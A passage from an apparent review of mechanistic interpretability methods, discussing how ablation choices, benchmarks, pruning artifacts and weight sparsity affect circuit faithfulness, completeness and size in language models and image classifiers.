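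These criteria can also conflict, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that there may be no circuit that satisfies all of them. If minimality means having the fewest parts, it favours leaving out backups. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four versions of minimality. The weakest requires only that a circuit contain some component whose removal breaks its faithfulness, and the strongest requires that no faithful circuit be smaller. In the network with heads A and B, a circuit of A alone and a circuit of B alone both meet the strongest version, but both are incomplete.

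*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyzes nearly the same example, in which two internal nodes each copy an input of 0 or 1 and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The two one-node circuits are equally faithful and equally minimal, but changing one node at a time can rule out both. If a researcher sets the first node to 0 when the input is 1, the network still outputs 1 because of the second node, while a circuit with only the first node outputs 0.

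### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The 87% figure depends on how Wang and colleagues removed the rest of the model. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that used the same template but three different names. This erases information about which name is repeated but keeps information about the grammar. Setting the outputs to zero would have erased both.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identify six choices that define an ablation:

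- **Granularity:** whether the parts are whole layers, attention heads, neurons or features.
- **Component:** whether to ablate a part's entire output (a node), its connection to one later part (an edge), or a whole path from input to output, as in causal scrubbing.
- **Value:** whether to insert zeros, random noise, an average or the activation from another input.
- **Token positions:** whether to ablate a part everywhere or only at certain words.
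- **Direction:** whether to damage a normal run or to repair a damaged one.
- **Set:** whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

They compared seven published circuit studies, and no two had made the same six choices. They then retested the indirect-object circuit under different combinations of those choices. Ablating edges gave much higher scores than ablating nodes. Replacing activations with those from other sentences gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and ablating at every token position lowered the scores further. Scores ranged from below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name, to above 100%. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so the test that fits it best ablates edges at those positions. The median score in that test was well over 100%.

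A circuit's faithfulness score even depends on the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they computed the percentages first.

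An average can also hide large differences between prompts. On some prompts the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. The circuit also did systematically better when the repeated name came first in the sentence. A circuit's overshoots and undershoots can therefore cancel out so that it matches the model on average, much as errors cancel when causal scrubbing accepts a false explanation.

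The inserted value can even carry misleading information. Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. With everything replaced by averages, the model was right about a third of the time, as if guessing. With activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, both the fully ablated model and the circuit were right 0% of the time, because the inserted activations pointed to the wrong sport. (The researchers who found this circuit were trying to locate the recall step and didn't present it as a full explanation.)

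Knowing the right circuit does not necessarily remove these problems. Researchers can know the circuit in advance by using Tracr, which compiles a short program directly into the weights of a tiny transformer, with no training. One such network outputs, at each position in a string, the share of characters so far that are the letter x. Its attention layer needs the positions of the characters, which it receives along an edge from the input.

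Whether that edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation. The edge seems essential when it is set to zero, because this destroys the position information and breaks the network. Replacing its value with one from another string leaves that information intact, since the positions are the same in every string, so the edge seems irrelevant. An earlier study of automated circuit discovery used zero ablation to define the correct circuit but tested algorithms that insert values from other inputs, so the algorithms appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, all three algorithms recovered the circuits of both compiled networks perfectly.

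This is the most convincing part of the argument, since nobody disputes how a compiled network works. The choice of ablation helps to define the task. In the indirect-object sentences, zero ablation tests how the model predicts both that a name should come next and which name it should be, while replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences tests only how it predicts which name.

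Miller and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers decide which task they expect a circuit to do, choose an ablation that suits that task, and describe the ablation exactly. They also recommend testing a circuit specified by edges or token positions at that level of detail, and reporting the worst cases and the variation between prompts as well as the average. They think many of the other choices often have no single correct method.

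### A benchmark for circuit discovery

One response is to fix the choices for everyone. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has four tasks, set counterfactual inputs for the ablations and a private test set. A method has to propose circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. The benchmark computes the faithfulness f at each size and combines the results into two areas:

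CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Both integrals run from k = 0 to k = 1, where k is the share of the model's edges in the circuit Cₖ. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a method finds parts that help with the task, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits' behavior is from the model's, so 0 is ideal. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers might reach f = 1.2, which would improve its CPR but worsen its CMD. CMD is therefore closer to a test of how well a circuit explains the model.

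For Llama-3.1 8B, the largest model tested, the best methods beat randomly chosen edges by a wide margin:

| Task | CMD, random edges | CMD, best method |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Two-digit arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Questions about the colour of an object | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| School science questions, easy | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| School science questions, hard | 0.74 | 0.18 |

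The best scores are for the two heavily studied tasks, and the worst is for the hardest questions. The area is measured on a linear scale, so circuits with up to 1% of the edges cover only 1% of the range. A method that needs 1% of the edges for a faithful circuit can therefore score almost the same as one that needs 0.1%, although its circuit is ten times as large. The areas are useful for comparing discovery methods, as Mueller and colleagues intend, but they are a poor measure of how short an explanation is.

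The benchmark's results also confirm that the choice of ablation matters. On the indirect-object task with GPT-2-small, a fast gradient-based method had a CMD of 0.03 when it used the benchmark's own counterfactual ablations to find circuits, and 0.29 when it used mean ablations.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to implement a known circuit for indirect objects. They scored methods by the chance that a true edge ranks above a false one, so guessing gives about 0.5. The best method scored 0.81. Measuring each edge's exact effect individually scored only 0.28, although it had the best CMD on GPT-2-small. Mueller and colleagues had run this method on fewer examples because it is slow, but they also point out that single-edge effects may not predict what happens when several edges are removed together. For example, if two heads are redundant, removing either one alone has no effect.

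*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports notable gains on the benchmark from combining several discovery methods and from filtering out components whose contributions are unstable.

### Several circuits for one task

A better score doesn't mean a method has found the only circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs on simple logic functions, such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. Many circuits matched the network's output on every input, and several arrangements of logic gates could describe the same circuit.

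Those circuits only had to match the network's answers, so a completeness test might have ruled some of them out. But Méloux and colleagues also started from candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. More than one algorithm got a perfect score in the same network, so non-uniqueness also occurs in small models and under stricter tests.

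Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the same problem in language models. Their task was to continue a repeated sequence of words, such as predicting D after A B C D … A B C. They drew three samples from each of five word sets, four covering different frequency ranges and one mixed. Running the ACDC discovery algorithm on each sample in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave them 75 circuits. ACDC removes edges one by one as long as the output barely changes.

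Every circuit did better than all 100 random circuits with the same number of edges. In models with at least 160 million parameters, each circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Ablating the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to below 0.5% in the other six. Barez and colleagues recommend comparisons with random components of the same size, but this test is easy to pass. Random edges in the benchmark have a CMD of about 0.75, the same as circuits that recover nothing even with half of the model's edges.

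The circuits varied a lot. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different samples of the same frequency range shared on average only 39% of their combined edges. Yet circuits worked about as well on another sample from the same range as on their own, with accuracy between 99% and 102% of the original. Makou and colleagues conclude that the algorithm picks one of many interchangeable circuits. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared for at least three of the five word sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

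These circuits resemble the example with D, A and B. D and A form one circuit that does the task, and D and B form another. Removing either circuit disables the network because both contain D. A good score on Marks and colleagues' completeness test therefore doesn't show that a circuit is unique or that it includes the alternatives.

Makou and colleagues also found that circuits scored much higher on a looser test. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, even those the circuit leaves out. For the connections common to all five word sets, this raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

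Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion using GPT-2-small and the indirect-object task. Mahale varied seven choices, including the discovery objective, the ablation and the metric, using only options from published implementations. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined edges, and agreement in what the circuits did was close to chance (a kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late layers.

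Part of the low overlap comes from differences in size. About a third of the circuits had just 10 edges, and a circuit of 10 edges can't have more than 5% in common with one of 200. But even when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs differed in whether the behaviour was mainly in early, middle or late layers. The figure for random circuits was 38%, so the discovered circuits carry some information.

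The two studies may be compatible. Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed, selected thresholds that gave faithful circuits and changed only the input words. Mahale changed the ablation and the metric, which, if Miller and colleagues are right, partly changes the task, so it is unsurprising that the circuits behaved differently. Together, the studies suggest that a circuit's function can be stable when researchers fix a good method, but its list of edges is not. If cleanness requires a short description, it is much better to describe the function than to list the edges.

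### Why completeness is harder in a pretrained network

Nanda and colleagues' addition network easily passed similar tests when they kept or removed its ten key directions. It has so few possible inputs that the tests can cover all of them. Because it has five key frequencies, Wang and colleagues' stricter completeness test would need only 2⁵ = 32 comparisons. The network also has just one task, so any part that doesn't contribute to it is a leftover.

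In a language model, the parts outside a circuit support other behaviours, and many parts inside it do too. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring specificity, which is the effect of an ablation on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of others. This helps identify shared parts, but the result depends on which other behaviours the researcher thinks to include.

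A circuit is complete at best for the prompts tested, because nobody can list all the inputs. Wang and colleagues used their understanding of the indirect-object circuit to write prompts that cause errors, adding a sentence that repeats the right name, such as "Mary had a good day." The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated the wrong name. With the right name repeated, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis doesn't cover. Predicting this weakness is good evidence that the explanation is partly right, but the experiment also shows that a small change to the prompt can make the explanation incomplete.

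Near-perfect scores are possible on narrow tasks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on choosing the verb form that agrees with a subject, such as "is" or "are". About 200 MLP neurons were enough for almost ideal faithfulness and completeness, as Marks and colleagues define them. The basis mattered here too, since describing the MLPs by their neurons' activations gave circuits about 100 times smaller than describing them by the coordinates of their output vectors, which have no preferred axes.

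However, this test used four simple sentence patterns and one comparison between two verb forms. It also ablated only MLP neurons, so the attention heads kept working outside the circuit, as the MLPs did in the study of GPT-2-small. A score near the ideal means that these neurons control the choice of verb form in such sentences, but not that they explain how the model finds the subject.

A complete circuit can also be too large for anyone to interpret. Marks and colleagues studied the same kind of task in Pythia-70M, using features from sparse autoencoders. To limit the number of features they had to label, they analyzed one circuit of just 86 nodes. They could describe it as a plausible algorithm that detects whether the subject is singular or plural and carries this information past a relative clause, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

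Even a complete circuit for every task researchers have studied would cover only a small part of what a language model does. Lindsey set out new priorities for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce.

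## Circuit size, and how pruning can make a circuit look cleaner than the network

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour well and still be too large to understand, so researchers also measure its size. They choose a target loss for a task, search for the smallest circuit that reaches it, and count the circuit's nodes (its parts) or its edges (the connections between parts).

Any such count is only an upper limit, because nobody can try every combination of parts in a network of realistic size. A search that deletes one part at a time can also stop before it reaches the smallest circuit. Suppose one head adds 10 to a logit and another subtracts 10. Removing either head alone ruins the answer, but removing both changes nothing. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* calls a circuit locally minimal if no single part can be removed, and subset-minimal if no set of parts of any size can be removed.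 A circuit with both heads can therefore be locally minimal without being subset-minimal.

### Effective sparsity on the parity task

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) uses circuit size to follow a small network through grokking. The network receives 40 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and must output the product of three of them. The input doesn't indicate which three matter. This is a parity task because the product is −1 when an odd number of the three are −1. The network has one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons and learns from 1,000 examples with weight decay.

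Merrill and colleagues rank the neurons by the size of their incoming weights, then delete them from the lowest up for as long as every prediction on a set of inputs stays the same. The neurons left form what they call the active subnetwork, and the number of them is the effective sparsity, so a low value means a sparse network. The effective sparsity fell by orders of magnitude just as the test loss dropped, and the five networks they trained ended up with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 active neurons. The weights of these neurons grew rapidly while those of the others decayed, which is another reason the total weight norm is hard to interpret.

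The final sizes fit a simple recipe. Three numbers can form eight patterns, and eight neurons can each detect one of them. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version with six neurons, and they speculate that the networks learn one of these two solutions. But four neurons are enough. If X is the sum of the three numbers, their product is

1 + 2·ReLU(X − 1) − ReLU(X + 1) − ReLU(−X − 1)

where the fourth neuron supplies the constant 1. For three 1s, X is 3 and the formula gives 1 + 4 − 4 − 0 = 1. If one of them is −1, X is 1 and the result is 1 + 0 − 2 − 0 = −1. None of the five networks found this solution, so a network that generalizes perfectly may still use more parts than it needs.

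Effective sparsity doesn't require a Fourier basis, but it assumes that neurons are the right parts to count. The addition network would have many active neurons, although its algorithm needs only ten directions. Like the weight norm, the ranking depends on how each neuron's weights are scaled.

### Transformers with one nonzero weight in a thousand

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make language models learn small circuits during training. They trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The models start out dense, and the share of nonzero weights falls over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream.

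A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single coordinate that a block reads from the residual stream or writes to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads one coordinate and writes to another forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. One is whether a string should end with a single or a double quote, and another is whether one or two brackets should close a list. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit as follows:

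1. Assign every node an adjustable number, called a mask. If the number is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise, its activation stays fixed at its average over the training text.
2. Adjust the masks by gradient descent to reduce the loss on the task plus a small penalty for every node that remains. Switching a node on or off is too abrupt for gradients, so the updates use a smooth approximation of the switch.
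3. Vary the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15, equivalent to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. At this stage, a correction that shifts and rescales the logits is also allowed.
4. Count the edges between the remaining nodes, and take the geometric mean over all 20 tasks.

The search takes a lot of compute because tuning the settings requires 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task. The geometric mean limits the influence of any one large circuit. For example, circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 but an ordinary average of 505.

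The circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. This ratio was roughly the same at every target loss. When Gao and colleagues ran the reverse test and ablated only the circuit, the model's performance on the task collapsed.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit's main components, two neurons and two attention channels, have 41 edges to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to this circuit.

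The circuit for counting brackets is less tidy, but it led to a better test. The model detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text, and closes two lists if the average is high enough. An average gets diluted in a long text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. The unpruned model did fail, as did dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation because the failure occurs with nothing removed. The published diagram has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, partly because the researchers removed another 59 seemingly redundant attention channels and neurons by hand and rescaled two of the remaining nodes to compensate.

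### The cost of sparse weights

If a model's total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes its circuits smaller but raises its pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues reduced both circuit size and loss by making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. Training on more text lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues couldn't keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights (GPT-2-small has 124 million weights). A year later, Barez and colleagues still described scaling sparse models while keeping them interpretable as a challenge.

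Small circuits for 20 simple tasks also leave most of a model unexplained, as OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges. A follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, used a language model to write a short explanation of when a given weight matters anywhere in the training text, then checked the explanation on new text. This worked for 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5% to 9% in two dense ones. Sparse models therefore have an advantage even without pruning, but most of their weights still lack a short explanation.

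Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to study existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense model, and trained "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect, and they describe these results as preliminary.

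### A small circuit for a nonsense task

A replication published in 2026 confirmed much of the main result and showed why it can mislead. It used models trained on short stories and measured circuit size by counting nodes. On two of its three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. Counting nodes is a useful check because a sparse network has fewer edges between any given set of nodes, so counting edges can make its circuits look smaller even if they have just as many nodes.

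In one of the tasks, the model must continue a phrase with "he" or "she" to match a name. The replication's author replaced the right answers with nonsense, so that a male name called for "is" and a female name for "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes. The difference in size is mildly reassuring, but pruning still found a circuit for a rule that the original model had no reason to learn.

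This is possible because pruning is a kind of training. In a network with 10,000 nodes, there are about 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 of them, and the search picks a combination that happens to give the desired answers. Researchers had already found that masking image networks with random weights could make them perform well.

Circuits for the real tasks also work differently from the models they came from. In the full model, one attention head focuses on the name. In the pruned version, it attends equally to every word, and the circuit relies on channels that are active almost only on names. Another node responds to male names in the full model but to female names after pruning, with the opposite sign. A third node detects questions only in the pruned version. Labels for these nodes based on the pruned circuit would misdescribe the original network.

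Pruning can produce a circuit that is small and accurate on the pruning set but implements a different rule from the one the model mostly uses. In a simplified indirect-object task, the model has to choose a pronoun that matches the first of two names. The prompts used for pruning always contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules disagree when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such prompts, so it mostly used the first rule. Of 100 pruning runs that differed only in random seed, 77 reached the target loss of 0.15, but many of these produced circuits that were almost always wrong when the genders matched.

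### The normalization loophole and a proposed remedy

Pruning can also inflate a circuit's apparent performance through normalization layers, which divide a vector by its overall size. Suppose the full model's final vector has a length of 10 and a component of 1 in the direction of the right answer. Dividing by the length reduces that component to 0.1. A pruned circuit might contribute only 0.2 in that direction, but if its whole vector has a length of 0.28, the result is 0.71, so a fifth of the original signal has about seven times the effect on the logits.

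The replication closed this loophole by making each normalization layer divide by the same number as in the full model. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach a given loss. They also generalized better to names of the same gender in the wider of two models but worse in the narrower one, so normalization can't be the only problem.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) found that the loophole can also distort comparisons between networks. Zhang studied image classifiers before and after removing 70% or 90% of their weights, and looked for circuits that reproduce a model's decisions about one class of image. Zhang required each normalization layer in a circuit to divide by at least as much as it did in the full model. Without this rule, circuits from the original and 70%-sparse models lost far more accuracy than those from the 90%-sparse models, which made the sparsest models look simpler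 than they were.

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that mean ablation is a weak test and that their circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing. But they thought mean ablation was unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help. That is plausible for a randomly chosen set of nodes, but pruning searches for the rare sets whose ablation helps performance.

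The replication doesn't settle how serious this is for the original results, because it mostly set the removed nodes to zero instead of their average. Its author chose zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that using averages would have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for the task of matching a pronoun to a name. The author applies the conclusion only to the pruning algorithm. Weight-sparse training may still produce simpler models, but testing that would require a more faithful pruning method.

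In response, researchers who work on parameter decomposition proposed that the test remove random subsets of what lies outside the circuit, or the most damaging subsets an adversary can find, instead of removing everything at once. A circuit that works only because all the other nodes are missing would then fail. Bushnaq and colleagues use the same kind of test when they decompose a network's weights. The adversary needs limits, such as having to choose a single set of removals for a whole batch of inputs, because it could otherwise exploit random noise to break a faithful circuit.

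### Small circuits in ordinary models

Weight-sparse training would matter less if ordinary models already had small circuits. Arora and colleagues argue that they do, based on circuits for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Their neuron circuits became as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features at the same faithfulness, without additional training. Counting neurons instead of output coordinates removed much of the gap in size, and a better method of estimating which neurons matter removed the rest.

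The connections between neurons are much harder to summarize. When Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most important neurons and removed edges, they had to keep about 100,000 edges for a faithfulness of just over 80%. A circuit's diagram can therefore be unreadable even when its list of neurons is short. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

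Their best example of a readable circuit answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" An automatic search found 257 important neurons, and the researchers selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Strengthening or suppressing five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For instance, suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. This is good evidence that the labels are meaningful, although the readable part is less than a tenth of the circuit.

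Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) go further in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which accompanies Cammarata's essay on clean networks. They describe MLP neurons in general as sparse, predictable and easy to explain concisely. If they are right, researchers may not need to replace neurons with other units, though a description in terms of legible neurons can still be long.

Circuit size also depends on the choice of units, and changing the units can make a circuit smaller without changing the model much. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a pretrained weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. The intermediate values between the two matrices become the new nodes, each with only a few connections. In GPT-2 and in Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, this gave circuits with fewer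 nodes and edges than transcoders did. Yan and colleagues compared circuits only when the two methods gave nearly equal losses before pruning (within 0.001), so the difference in size comes from how each method divides up the computation.

### A sparse transformer as a test bed

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a five-layer language model, trained on simple children's stories, whose units are known in advance. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at each token. This limits activations, while Gao and colleagues mainly limited weights.

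The neurons are fairly easy to describe. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe each of 100 neurons and then use the description to predict which new pieces of text would activate it. The predictions were 87% accurate, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. This kind of sparsity may also require a smaller increase in model size than sparse weights do. Within the range they tested, reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 while keeping the same loss required an MLP only about 2.3 times as wide.

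For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98%. With all but 11 neurons set to zero, it kept 95% of that probability, and with only those 11 set to zero it kept 20%. In 14 of 15 further prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to keep 95%, and the median was 12. Each circuit is for a single prompt, so it doesn't have to handle any variation in the input.

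The model is mainly useful for testing methods meant to recover a network's true features. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer and compared what they learned with the real neurons' output vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder, although both had the right number of features. The model is less useful for judging circuit size because, although its neurons are known, nobody knows which of them it needs to predict "eat".

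### When circuit sizes are comparable

Circuit sizes can be compared between networks only if researchers count the same units, use the same ablation, set the same target, and check the circuits on inputs outside the pruning set. Published sizes rarely meet these conditions.

| Circuit | What counts as a node | Removed nodes become | Target | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string, Gao and colleagues | Neurons, attention channels, coordinates read or written | Their average | Loss of 0.15 | 12 |
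| Matching a pronoun, the replication | Much the same | Zero | Loss below about 0.05 | About 10 |
| Verb agreement, Arora and colleagues | MLP neurons | Their average | Faithfulness near 1 | About 200 |
| One prompt, Korznikov and colleagues | MLP neurons | Zero | 95% of the original probability | 12 (median) |
| One class of image, Zhang | Activations at eight places in each block | Their average | Moderate agreement with the model | About 11,000 |

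The two circuits of size 12 have little in common. The first covers a whole task and includes attention channels, while the second covers one prompt and counts only MLP neurons.

In Zhang's results, pruning made circuits smaller when measured in weights but not in nodes. At 70% sparsity, circuits in the pruned image classifiers had about a third as many weights as the original model's circuits, and at 90% they had a ninth as many. But they included slightly more of the model's nodes, by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points. Pruning had removed weights throughout the model, so counting only weights would have wrongly suggested that the circuits were simpler. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' results, because their models were sparse for much of training and could learn computations suited to that sparsity.

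Even the details of the search can affect circuit size more than the choice of network does. On 20 of the classes, circuits from one of the 90%-sparse models were 1.5 percentage points larger than the original model's when Zhang shuffled the training images, and 6.1 points larger when all the images of the class came first. The difference for this model was no longer clear when Zhang replaced removed activations with those from other images instead of averages.

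Circuits pruned to the same task loss may not reproduce their networks equally well. If two networks have losses of 0.01 and 0.14 on a task, a circuit with a loss of 0.15 reproduces the second network much better than the first. A target based on correct answers also rewards a circuit for fixing its network's mistakes. Zhang therefore trained circuits to match each model's own decisions and pruned them until they agreed with their models equally well. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) recommends testing circuits at a range of sizes and reporting agreement separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong, where agreement means giving the same wrong answer.

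The check on new inputs should include cases where different rules give different answers, like the sentences with two names of the same gender. More examples of the kind used for pruning would not have exposed the faulty circuits. Testing a circuit's importance in the network itself also helps. Zhang removed 70% of a model's weights without retraining it, then restored only those that lay inside the original circuit for one class. This undid 93% of the damage to the model's predictions for the classes, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. Circuits found with masks can therefore identify what a model depends on, but these contained about 15% of the model's 74,160 nodes, which is far too many for a short description.
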